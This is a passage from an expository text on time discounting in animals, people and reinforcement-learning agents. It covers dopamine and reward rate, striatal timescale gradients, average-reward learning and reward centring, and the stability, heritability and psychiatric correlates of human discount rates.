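An animal also decides how fast to act, and a high average reward rate, ρ, should make it act faster. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) proposed that the background level of dopamine carries ρ, and so signals to the rest of the brain how much reward a second is worth. This tonic level changes more slowly than the phasic signals, the brief bursts and pauses in firing that carry the prediction errors in earlier sections.

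In their model, a rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever, along with the time τ that it will take over it. (In this model τ is a latency, not a time constant.) Speed takes effort, which costs C/τ. Slowness costs ρτ, the reward that the rat could otherwise have earned. For tasks that pay after a number of presses, the best latency minimises the sum of the two costs:

d/dτ (C/τ + ρτ) = −C/τ² + ρ = 0, so τ* = √(C/ρ)

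If C is 4 and ρ is 1, the rat should take 2 seconds over each press. If ρ rises to 4, it should take 1 second, so quadrupling the reward rate halves the latency.

The formula is the same whatever the action is for, which explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including things that bring no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so ρ is higher, and the lever-pressing time lost to slow grooming is worth more.

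Niv and colleagues simulated a loss of dopamine by cutting ρ by 60%, which lengthens the best latency by about 58%. The simulated rats pressed less, and the drop was larger when each pellet required many presses, as in real rats with damaged dopamine supplies. In the model, this happens because a rat that earns a pellet with every press spends most of the session eating, so pressing more slowly barely reduces its total number of presses.

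The model also separates the immediate effects of dopamine depletion from those that develop through learning. In one experiment, rats choose between four pellets behind a barrier and one pellet in the open. Healthy rats usually climb the barrier, while rats with depleted dopamine come to prefer the single pellet. Niv and colleagues attribute the switch to weakened phasic signals, which gradually change what the rats learn about each option. They predict that on the first trial after depletion, a rat should still choose the barrier but act more slowly. Other researchers have found that depleted rats take longer to reach the food when they do climb, although this doesn't show what happens on the first trial.

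The brain might not need a separate mechanism to compute ρ. If phasic dopamine signals the prediction error r + V(s′) − V(s), the values cancel when we add up the errors over a long period, because each state's value is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the total reward, which we divide by the time to get the average. Dopamine that builds up slowly from many bursts could therefore track ρ. Niv and colleagues think this is at most part of the explanation, for two reasons. A rat that has just become hungry should speed up before it has eaten anything, and partly separate mechanisms control the bursts and the slowly changing dopamine level.

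Several later findings support the link between reward rate and speed. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine’s Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* cites reports that rats release more dopamine when more frequent rewards make them respond faster. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (Lan and Browning, 2022) describes an experiment by Ulrik Beierholm and colleagues in which L-DOPA, a drug the body turns into dopamine, strengthened the connection between people's recent reward rate and their speed. *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor* (Griffiths and Beierholm, 2017) reports that people slow down as the overall rate of punishment rises, even though an immediate threat speeds them up. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson’s Disease Across Scales* (Nair, Guha and colleagues, 2026), patients with Parkinson's disease, who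 lose dopamine neurons, move as though they underestimate the value of their time.

It is still unclear whether dopamine affects speed because it represents the opportunity cost. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested healthy people on two tasks that required effort and found an effect of dopamine on vigour that didn't depend on opportunity cost. Dopamine might instead make effort feel less demanding, which would lower C in the formula and speed up the same actions.

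A discounting agent also has a reason to hurry. If a state ahead is worth V, the agent loses roughly −ln γ × V for each second of delay, or about a tenth of V when γ is 0.9 per second. This loss grows as the agent gets closer to a reward, whereas ρ stays the same. Lloyd and Dayan suggest that a signal tracking this growing loss could explain the dopamine ramps recorded in rats running through mazes. So even if experiments clearly showed that dopamine tracks the value lost through delay, the brain could still have a discount factor.

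### Reward rates over a limited past

An animal can't observe its reward rate over an infinite future. Namboodiri and colleagues propose that it looks back over a limited stretch of its own past and picks the option that gives the best rate over that stretch plus the coming delay. Suppose it has earned reward at a rate a over the last T seconds. If it now waits t seconds for a reward r, its rate over the whole period is (aT + r)/(T + t). An immediate reward of size v would give (aT + v)/T. The two are equal when

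v = (r − at)/(1 + t/T)

The numerator subtracts the opportunity cost, and the denominator is that of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T. An animal that looks back over a shorter period (a smaller T) therefore discounts more steeply. In the earlier choice between 1 unit after 2 seconds and 3 units after 8 seconds, with a = 0.1 units per second and T = 10 seconds, the rewards are worth 0.67 and 1.22, so the animal prefers the larger one. If T is 1 second, they are worth 0.27 and 0.24, and it prefers the smaller one.

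The subtracted cost works like a fixed penalty for waiting, so the formula fits the magnitude effect in people but not its apparent absence in pigeons and rats. Nobody knows in advance what T should be for a given animal, so the theory can fit almost any k unless someone measures T separately. (Brain regions do differ in how far back their neurons track rewards.)

### The dispute over reward spacing

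Namboodiri's laboratory later challenged the TD account of dopamine. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. After an important event such as a reward, the brain works out which earlier events tend to come before it more often than chance, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In many experiments, this model predicts the same signals as TD learning. Where the predictions differed, Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine release in mice followed their model. For example, the response to randomly timed drops of sugar water grew with experience, although the mice could never predict the drops.

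The spacing of rewards provides another test. Under TD learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, one pairing of a cue with a reward closes 10% of the gap between the animal's prediction and the true value, and 20 pairings close 88%. In later experiments from the same laboratory, Dennis Burke and colleagues found that the amount mice learned from each pairing rose in proportion to the time between rewards. Over a fixed period, removing up to 19 of every 20 pairings did not reduce how much the mice learned.

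Switching to the average-reward version of TD learning helps only a little. When rewards are rare, the average reward rate ρ is low, so a cue stands out more against it. But with each pairing, the agent still closes the same fraction of the gap between its prediction and the target. Making the learning rate depend on the spacing would fit the data without explaining why brains work that way.

The backward-looking model of Jeong and colleagues also has problems. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of an odour with water. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original odour. When a second odour came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. The backward-looking model doesn't predict this difference. TD learning does, provided that the animal has a suitable internal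 representation of the time between trials. But TD learning's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states, which makes the theory harder to refute.

The dispute affects how to interpret the discount factors that Masset and colleagues estimated for single neurons, because their estimates assume that dopamine signals a TD error. If that assumption were wrong, the responses would still shrink with delay, but the fitted γ might reflect how far back a neuron's circuit searches for causes and be a poor measure of how far ahead the animal looks.

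### Discounting in tasks that never end

In AI, the case for average reward is strongest in continuing tasks, which have no episodes. A small agent can store a separate value for every state and find a policy that is best in all of them. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so improving its behaviour in one state can make it worse in another. Engineers then need a single number to rank policies. A natural choice is the average value of all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

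Abhishek Naik and colleagues argued in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that the discount factor then drops out. If we look in on the agent at a random moment, its expected reward is ρ at that step and at every later one, so its average discounted value is

ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ)

In the three-position loop, a γ of 0.9 gives values of 8.97 for A, 9.96 for B and 11.07 for C. Their average is 10, or 1/(1 − 0.9). Changing γ multiplies every policy's average by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Maximising this average discounted value therefore also maximises ρ.

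The result depends on the weighting. If only the value from one particular starting state matters, γ affects the ranking again. Jiang and colleagues showed that a lower γ can still reduce noise when used as a setting in the training algorithm.

Naik and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Reward Centering* (2024), which subtracts a running estimate of ρ from every reward before ordinary discounted learning. In the loop with γ = 0.999, the values are about 999, 1,000 and 1,001, so the agent has to learn a constant of about 1,000 before it can detect the small differences that guide its choices. Centring changes the rewards to −1, −1 and 2, and the values to about −1, 0 and 1. The method improved learning in continuing tasks, and the improvement grew as γ approached 1, which removes one practical reason for giving agents short horizons.

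### How far ahead an average-reward agent looks

The average-reward objective sets no limit on how far ahead rewards count, but it subtracts the reward the agent would otherwise have collected while doing a job. If the average reward rate ρ is 0.1 units per second, a job that yields 50 units after 100 seconds is worth 50 − 10 = 40. A job that yields 50 units after 600 seconds isn't worth starting, because the agent would forgo 60 units. The subtraction applies only if the job occupies the agent. If the agent can keep collecting reward at the same rate in the meantime, it should accept the 50 units at any delay.

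Average-reward and discounting agents differ most clearly in how they treat investments. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and could stop earning for 1,000 steps to build a tool that then brings in 1.01 units per step for ever. An average-reward agent builds it, even if the work takes a million steps. A discounting agent builds it only if its effective horizon is longer than about 100,000 steps. This indifference to any finite delay is why average-reward agents also appear in formal results about power-seeking. It can also be a defect, since ρ is the same whether the agent starts work today or after a million idle steps. An agent that compares relative values does prefer to start sooner, because each idle step subtracts ρ from the relative value. The objective also assumes that the agent can always get back to a good state, so that its long-run average doesn't depend on where it begins.

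Animals that behave like rate maximisers don't necessarily look far ahead. A bird can follow Charnov's rule by comparing the next few berries with its memory of recent meals. Its long-run intake will be close to the best possible, even though it never considers anything beyond the next minute. Blanchard and Hayden claim only that monkeys are efficient over delays of several seconds. Their experiment shows that behaviour can be fairly patient even when the fitted discount rate is steep, but it doesn't test whether a monkey would give up juice today to have more next week.

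## Gradients of timescale across the striatum and cortex

Dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates. If neurons with short horizons sent dopamine to one part of the brain and neurons with long horizons to another, an animal would have several discount rates, each tied to a different kind of behaviour. There is good reason to expect this, because behaviours differ in how long their results take. A songbird practising its song has to connect a sound with muscle movements it made a fraction of a second earlier, while a hunting animal may work for hours before it eats.

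The striatum is the obvious place to look for a gradient of timescales, since it receives much of the brain's dopamine. Neuroscientists usually divide it into three regions. They associate the dorsolateral striatum, on the upper outer side, with movement and habit, the dorsomedial striatum with more deliberate thought, and the ventral striatum, at the bottom, with motivation. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum.

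### Three regions of the rat striatum

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in all three regions of freely moving rats. They used a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, and recorded the glow through an optical fibre. The signal averages dopamine from many nerve endings around the fibre, so it can't show whether neighbouring cells differ.

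Even when the rats had no task, dopamine levels changed rapidly and almost constantly in the dorsolateral striatum, and slowly and sporadically in the ventral striatum. The dorsomedial striatum was in between. When a pellet dispenser clicked unexpectedly, dopamine rose in all three regions. The rise was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum. Dorsal regions clear dopamine faster, but Mohebi and colleagues think that faster clearance alone can't explain such different patterns.

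The regions also differed in how far back they tracked rewards. Rats poked their noses into ports for pellets, and the chance of getting one changed without warning. A click is less surprising when pellets have been frequent, so it should evoke a smaller dopamine response, and it did in all three regions. The researchers calculated a running reward rate in which a pellet from t seconds ago has a weight of e^(−t/τ). With τ = 30 seconds, a pellet from a minute ago counts 14% as much as a new one, and with τ = 300 seconds it counts 82% as much. They tried values of τ from 1 to 2,500 seconds. The value that best predicted the dopamine responses was shortest for the dorsolateral striatum and longest for the ventral striatum.

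To measure discounting, the researchers trained five more rats with tones that signalled a possible pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In every region, dopamine rose more when the tone signalled a shorter delay. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an unexpected pellet, but in the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, whether the researchers fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves.

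Using an unexpected pellet to represent zero delay is a weakness, as it may have been in Kobayashi and Schultz's study of monkeys. If the click evokes a larger startle response in the dorsolateral striatum than in the other regions, discounting there would look too steep. But startle wouldn't explain why the regions also track rewards over different periods, so the ordering of their timescales doesn't depend on this comparison alone.

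Masset and colleagues found no relation between their neurons' discount factors and how far from the midline the electrodes were. This is weak evidence against a gradient, because they recorded from few lateral sites and only in the ventral tegmental area, which mainly supplies the ventral striatum. The dorsolateral striatum gets most of its dopamine from the substantia nigra. Discount factors could therefore vary from cell to cell within the ventral tegmental area and also differ, on average, between regions of the striatum.

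Mohebi and colleagues suggest that a brain region's discounting follows from how often its activity changes state. If every region applied the same discount factor at each change, regions that change faster would have shorter horizons in seconds, just as artificial agents do when their time steps are shorter.

### Why a long horizon slows learning about cues

A long horizon makes it harder to learn what a particular cue predicts. In another of Mohebi and colleagues' experiments, 13 rats heard tones that signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet about three seconds later. After 15 days, dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum rose strongly after the 75% tone and dipped after the 0% tone. Dopamine in the ventral striatum distinguished less well between the tones and still rose after the 0% tone. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded only weakly to any tone, but its response to the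 pellet was smaller after the 75% tone, which shows that some learning had occurred there.

The researchers reproduced the main features of this pattern with a neural network made of three subnetworks that differed only in their time constants, which were 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. They chose these values rather than measuring them in rat brains, so the 1,000-second constant doesn't show that the ventral striatum looks 17 minutes ahead.

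A simplified calculation shows why the time constants matter. Suppose trials start 25 seconds apart and yield half a pellet on average, as they did when the researchers mixed the three tones with unsignalled pellets. The table gives the discounted number of pellets, including those from later trials, that a fully trained learner would expect at the start of each tone.

| Time constant in the model | 75% tone | 25% tone | 0% tone |
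|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds ("dorsolateral") | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 seconds ("dorsomedial") | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 seconds ("ventral") | 20.4 | 19.9 | 19.7 |

With a time constant of 2 seconds, even a likely pellet is too far off to have much value when the tone starts. With 10 seconds, the tones have very different values. With 1,000 seconds, the learner predicts about 20 pellets whichever tone plays, because its horizon includes dozens of later trials. The best tone adds only 0.75 of a pellet to that total, while chance on the later trials typically changes it by more than two pellets. The learner therefore needs many trials to detect the difference. With extended training, the model's "ventral" subnetwork did learn to respond negatively to the 0% tone.

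This may also explain why other researchers have seen a large burst of dopamine in the ventral striatum at the start of a session. The animal learns from the first trial that many pellets are coming, which greatly raises the reward expected by a learner with a long horizon.

### A reversed gradient in people

Tanaka, Doya and colleagues (2004) found a gradient in people that runs the other way. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. *Prediction of Immediate and Future Rewards Differentially Recruits Cortico-Basal Ganglia Loops* reports that the lower front of the striatum was involved in predicting immediate rewards and the upper rear in predicting future ones.

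*Functional Model of Serotonin in Human Reward System* (Tanaka, 2006) describes the task in detail. Twenty people saw one of three shapes at a time and pressed one of two buttons, which determined both their payment and the next shape. In the short condition, the best strategy was to take about 20 yen on every trial. In the long condition, it was to lose about 20 yen twice to reach a shape that paid 100 yen. Both strategies earned 60 yen every three trials, but finding the second required a discount factor of at least 0.36 per trial.

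The researchers used each person's choices and payments to calculate what a TD learner would have predicted at each of six values of γ, from 0 to 0.99. They looked for brain areas whose activity followed each set of predictions or prediction errors. In the striatum, the activity that matched the prediction errors shifted from the lower front toward the upper back as γ increased. The insula, a fold of cortex that processes taste and bodily sensations, had a similar gradient for the predictions themselves.

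Mohebi and colleagues recorded dopamine release over fractions of a second, whereas Tanaka and colleagues used fMRI, which reflects many kinds of neural activity, and took one image every six seconds. Tanaka's long condition required people to remember a sequence and accept losses, so upper parts of the striatum might have been more active because the task was harder. The map of discount factors used a statistical threshold that didn't correct for the large number of brain locations tested.

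Evidence from brain damage favours the rat ordering. As Tanaka notes, Rudolf Cardinal and colleagues found in 2001 that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens more often chose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one. If the ventral striatum mainly handled short-term predictions, damaging it should have made the rats more patient.

A later addition to Tanaka and colleagues' paper casts doubt on whether any part of the striatum has a fixed horizon in seconds. Tanaka compared the gradient with one from a second experiment, in which people chose between smaller and larger amounts of juice. The positions agreed well when she expressed the timescales as γ per step, but not in seconds. A step in the first experiment lasted six seconds, so a γ of 0.99 gives a time constant of about ten minutes. Tanaka concluded that each part of the striatum has a timescale relative to the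 task. This would let a limited number of neurons handle decisions about both the next few seconds and the next few years. However, the evidence comes from only two experiments, both with short delays.

### Two systems or one value signal

Other imaging studies tested whether people have separate brain systems for impatience and patience. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller sums of money and larger sums at least two weeks later. The ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one option was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active for all the choices, regardless of delay. When people could have money that day but chose to wait, this second group of areas was more active relative to the first. The researchers linked the first group to β in Laibson's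 quasi-hyperbolic formula and the second to δ.

*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to thirsty people choosing between amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes, so it isn't specific to money.

But an area might respond more to immediate rewards simply because they are worth more. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.02 per day and chooses between $20 today and $25 in two weeks. The options are worth $20 and $19.50 to them. If both are delayed by another month, they are worth $12.50 and $13.30. An area that tracks value would be more active for the first pair, even if it discounted no more steeply than the rest of the brain.

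Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this explanation in 2007 by estimating each person's discount curve from their choices and checking whether brain activity followed it. Activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex matched the values implied by each person's choices. If the ventral striatum belonged to an impatient system, its activity should have fallen faster with delay than those values did. The study had only ten participants, according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*, but *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* cites several other studies that found signals of the discounted value of delayed rewards in these areas. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, the nucleus accumbens was more active when participants chose the larger, later reward, the opposite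 of what one would expect from a centre of impatience.

These results and the rat recordings are evidence against the idea that the ventral striatum in particular favors immediate rewards, but they don't show that the whole brain uses a single discount rate. Each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of a very large number of neurons, so a mix of many exponentially discounted values could look like a single hyperbolically discounted one. The lateral prefrontal cortex might also help people choose delayed rewards without having its own discount rate, for example by helping them keep the later reward in mind. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a review of the field, reported no agreement on what each region contributes to such choices.

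### Timescales in the cortex

The cortex also has gradients of timescale, but most of them concern memory or the pace of neural activity. John Murray and colleagues (2014) measured how long a neuron's firing in monkeys continued to resemble its earlier firing when nothing in particular was happening. This intrinsic timescale was shortest in sensory areas, at well under a tenth of a second in some, and rose to a few tenths of a second in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

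Uri Hasson and colleagues (2008) found much longer timescales when they scanned people watching silent films, some of which they had cut into pieces and shuffled. Early visual areas responded just as consistently to the shuffled films, since their responses depend only on what is on the screen at that moment. Some higher areas responded consistently only if about 12 seconds of the film were in order, and others only if about 36 seconds were. Hasson called the stretch of past input that affects an area's response its temporal receptive window.

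Iva Brunec and Ida Momennejad (2022) came closer to measuring foresight by scanning people's brains as they navigated long, realistic routes in a virtual city. The researchers compared each region's activity at each point on the route with a weighted sum of its activity at later points, giving less weight to more distant ones. The distance over which a region's current activity pattern resembled its later ones was shortest in the rear of the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory and navigation, and longest in the front of the prefrontal cortex. The front of the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, were in between.

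None of these measurements gives a discount rate for reward. A discount rate describes how much a future reward matters now, whereas Murray's and Hasson's measures describe how long the effects of past activity or input last. Brunec and Momennejad's predictive horizon does concern the future, but it covers where a person is about to be, and someone can foresee a place clearly without caring much about what happens there. Also, if a region's activity changes slowly, its current activity will resemble its activity shortly afterwards whether or not the region predicts anything, so researchers have to distinguish prediction from slow change.

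In TD learning, memory and discounting are independent. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 averages its predictions over roughly the last 100 experiences, but if its discount factor γ is 0, it uses this long memory only to predict the next reward. An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99 would forget quickly but value rewards 100 steps ahead.

The theory doesn't require memory and discounting to go together, so Mohebi and colleagues' finding that they do in the rat striatum is an empirical result. They suggest that the link may arise because an animal needs enough data to learn its predictions. An animal that predicts reward over the next minute can learn from several recent minutes, but one that predicts over the next hour needs several past hours. We can't use this explanation to convert one timescale into the other, and they note that the estimated window into the past can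 be longer than the window into the future.

Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning*, built an artificial network with a fast level and a slow level, and set each level's discount factor γ from its memory time constant τ using the formula γ = 1 − 0.16/τ. This gave γ = 0.92 for the fast level and 0.98 for the slow one. The network controlled a simulated robot that had to reach three targets in the right order. After training, the slow level represented which target came next, while the fast level handled the details of movement.

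The robot learned its actions using only the fast level's discount factor, γ = 0.92, which gives an effective horizon of 12.5 steps. Learning the slow level's values was an extra task. Without it, the robot learned more slowly but eventually succeeded about as often. A network can therefore carry out a sequence of sub-goals even when it learns its actions with a low discount factor. However, the robot received a reward at each target, so it never had to work through the whole sequence for a single distant reward.

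Connections from the cortex may still help to explain the gradients in the striatum. Smittenaar, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *Local striatal reward signals can be predicted from corticostriatal connectivity*, found that in people, the connections between a location in the striatum and the cortex predicted reward signals at that location. If slow areas of cortex project to one part of the striatum and fast areas to another, the striatum could get its timescales from them. Smittenaar and colleagues' result fits this idea, but they measured reward signals, not discount rates.

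### Serotonin and combining the predictions

If several regions predict reward over different timescales, the brain needs a way to turn their predictions into one action. Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that serotonin, a chemical messenger released throughout much of the brain, controls the discount factor. According to Tanaka, rats with damaged serotonin systems choose small immediate rewards more often, and drugs that imitate serotonin make such choices less common.

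Tanaka's more specific hypothesis is that several loops between the cortex and striatum learn in parallel, each with its own timescale, and serotonin determines which of them guides behaviour. An animal could then become more or less patient without learning new values. To test this, Tanaka and colleagues varied the amount of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, in people's diets and scanned their brains as they chose between a little juice soon and more juice later. When serotonin was low, activity in the ventral striatum correlated strongly with short-term predictions, and when it was high, activity in the dorsal striatum correlated strongly with long-term predictions. This fits the hypothesis but relies on the human gradient that the rat recordings contradict.

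Serotonin might also affect patience through learning. In another of Tanaka's experiments, people had to work out which of their earlier choices had led to a delayed gain or loss. When their serotonin was low, they were slower to learn from small delayed losses than from large ones. A model fitted to their choices suggested that their eligibility traces, the temporary records of recent events or actions that let a later outcome change the values attached to them, faded faster. If its traces fade too quickly, an animal with a normal discount factor may still choose the immediate reward and look impatient, because it hasn't learned that the other option leads to a later reward.

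The brain could also add the predictions together. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, suggest that the µAgents in their model, which vote on each action, might correspond to positions along Tanaka's gradient. Mohebi and colleagues' network also added its subnetworks' learning signals together to train a single actor.

Adding together the values from learners with different timescales can produce preference reversals, as in the earlier example with two learners, but consistently selecting a single exponential learner can't. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that impatience may grow as a reward approaches because short-horizon regions gradually become involved.

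The brain might combine several loops in some cases and rely on one in others. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* proposes that several loops acting together could produce hyperbolic choices, while people who discounted exponentially in its repeated choices for yen might have relied on one loop with a suitable rate, possibly selected by serotonin. The frontal cortex would also be involved at the longer delays used in questionnaires. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain arbitrates between timescales, and their rats never had to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

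## Whether a person's discount rate is a fixed trait

A person's k, the steepness of their hyperbolic discount curve, may be less fixed than an artificial agent's γ. If k is a built-in trait, it should stay much the same for years, run in families and barely change with income or mood, whereas if it reflects a person's circumstances, it should change when they do. Both views have decent evidence, partly because circumstances also tend to last.

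### How much people differ

Researchers often measure k with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kris Kirby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It has 27 questions, such as whether someone would rather have $54 today or $55 in 117 days. If a person has no preference between a smaller sum today and a larger one after D days, the hyperbolic formula gives

k = (larger sum/smaller sum − 1)/D

The table converts k to a half-value delay, 1/k, for the two most extreme questions and some group averages.

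| Who | k per day | Delay at which money loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no preference between $54 today and $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 | about 17 years |
| Thaler's participants, judging a three-month delay | 0.011 | 3 months |
| Kirby's comparison group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin users in the same study | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Someone with no preference between $11 today and $30 in a week | 0.25 | 4 days |

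The highest discount rate in the table is about 1,500 times the lowest, and the questionnaire can't measure rates outside that range, such as those of someone who always takes the money today or always waits. The well-known difference between heroin users and other people is only a factor of two, which is small by comparison.

### Stability over time

People who discount steeply on one occasion usually do so again. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 39 samples and found a correlation of 0.67 between first and later tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.72. If someone's impatience is one standard deviation above average on the first test, the best guess for the second is two-thirds of a standard deviation above average. The average discount rate didn't clearly change between tests. Reliability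 was highest for adults, money and retests within a month.

Longer gaps between tests don't lower the correlation much. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites work by Kirby that found correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* compares this with the reliability of personality traits. The correlations in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* were lower, between 0.52 and 0.59.

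Retests show that people differ consistently in their discount rate, k, but not whether this is because of a built-in parameter or lasting circumstances. Someone who is short of money in January is usually still short of money in March, so a person's k could be very stable even if it depended entirely on their bank balance.

### Genes and upbringing

Twin studies try to separate the genetic and environmental causes of differences in k. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose the k values of identical twins correlate at 0.5 and those of fraternal twins at 0.3. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 40%, the share of the variation that the method attributes to genes. Subtracting 0.4 from the identical twins' correlation of 0.5 leaves 10% for shared upbringing. The remaining 50% reflects measurement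 error and experiences the twins don't share. The method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than those of fraternal twins.

In *The genetics of impulsivity* (2015), Andrey Anokhin and colleagues asked 276 pairs of teenage twins to choose between smaller sums immediately and $100 later. The heritability of the discount rate, k, was 35% at age 16 and 55% at 18. In *The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (2023), Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo combined four twin studies and estimated heritability at 38%, with a confidence interval of 16% to 59%. Measurement error lowers such estimates. A retest correlation of 0.67 suggests that about a third of the variation in a single test is noise. If so, the 38% estimate implies a heritability of about 57% for the stable part of the variation.

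Kettlewell and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They gave 560 pairs of adult Australian twins choices for real money and measured each person's attitude to both risk and delay. In their preferred analysis, which adjusted for risk aversion, genes explained none of the variation in discounting and shared upbringing explained 33%. Without that adjustment, the estimated influence shifted from upbringing to genes.

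Risk aversion matters here because economists usually explain it by supposing that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last. Suppose two people both discount a reward by 40% over a month, and can have $50 now or $100 in a month. The first values money in proportion to the amount, so the delayed $100 is worth 100 × 0.6 = 60 to her, and she waits. The second values money by its square root, so the delayed $100 is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 to him and the immediate $50 is worth 7.1, and he takes the $50. He looks more impatient because he values the second $50 less than she does. If genes affect how quickly the value of extra money falls, that effect will look like an effect on patience in a study that doesn't account for it.

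The immediate reward is also usually the safer one, which creates a similar problem. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues, 2026) found that people who like very sweet drinks chose the sooner reward more often, and that their greater dislike of risk partly explained this.

One experiment with only 159 pairs of fraternal twins can't overturn the earlier twin studies, and Kettlewell and colleagues report that their estimates changed a great deal with the choice of model. But the experiment shows that k can be heritable even if impatience is not.

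Researchers can also look for the genes directly. Early studies tested a few plausible genes, mostly related to dopamine. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes their results as largely inconsistent and the studies as too small to detect the likely effects. Genome-wide studies instead test millions of common variants in very large samples. In *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) analysed 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had filled in Kirby's questionnaire. They found 11 regions of the genome associated with k, each with a small effect. The same group had linked a variant near the gene *GPM6B* to discounting in an earlier study of 23,217 people, but that association didn't replicate and was probably a false positive.

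Together, the common variants explained about 10% of the variation in k. Such estimates are usually lower than those from twins, because they miss rare variants and because twin studies may exaggerate the role of genes. Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, estimated 20% in children aged nine and ten, but with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

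Many of the genetic effects on k also aren't specific to discounting. A genetic correlation measures how far the same variants influence two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. Thorpe and colleagues found that k had a genetic correlation of −0.57 with years of education and −0.39 with intelligence. After they statistically removed the genetic influences shared with education, intelligence and executive function (the ability to control one's attention and actions), none of the 11 regions passed the usual threshold for significance, although seven passed a much weaker one. The education result is hard to interpret because patient people may stay in school longer, schooling may make people patient, or schooling may raise people's income, which makes waiting easier. The participants were also older, richer and better educated than most Americans, and all had European ancestry.

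k could change even if it were highly heritable, because heritability describes the differences between people in one population under its present conditions. If prices started doubling every month and everyone's k rose tenfold, twins could still resemble each other as much as before.

### Childhood to old age

Children discount more steeply than adults. Leonard Green, Astrid Fry and Joel Myerson found this in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (1994), which compared twelve-year-olds, students of about 20 and adults of about 68. The oldest group discounted least, but curves of the same mathematical form fitted all three groups. With only a dozen people in each group, the study could establish a large difference but not the age at which it ends.

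Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009), in *Age Differences in Future Orientation and Delay Discounting*, tested 935 people aged 10 to 30. Younger adolescents accepted smaller, sooner rewards more readily than people aged 16 and over, and most of the change had happened by about that age. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) followed teenagers who were 16 or 18 at the start for two years and found a modest further decline in discounting. Their ranking stayed fairly stable, with correlations of 0.67 for those who started at 16 and 0.76 for those who started at 18. Adolescents can become more patient as a group while keeping roughly the same ranking among their peers.

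The finding that older adults are more patient hasn't held up as well. *Temporal Discounting Across Adulthood* (Kendra Seaman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 37 studies with more than 100,000 participants and found a correlation of only −0.07 between age and discounting, not distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the reliable change with age therefore happens before adulthood. These studies compare people of different ages rather than following the same people for decades, so differences between generations could still hide an effect of ageing.

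### Psychiatric disorders

Michael Amlung and colleagues (2019), in *Delay Discounting as a Transdiagnostic Process in Psychiatric Disorders*, combined 43 studies that compared patients with healthy people. Discounting was steeper in people with depression, schizophrenia, borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder, bulimia and binge-eating disorder. The largest difference was 0.68 standard deviations, for bipolar disorder. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, this means a random patient with bipolar disorder would discount more steeply than a random healthy person about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. People with anorexia discounted less steeply than healthy people, by 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who refuses food now for the sake of a future weight is unusually patient in this narrow sense, so a low discount rate isn't always healthy.

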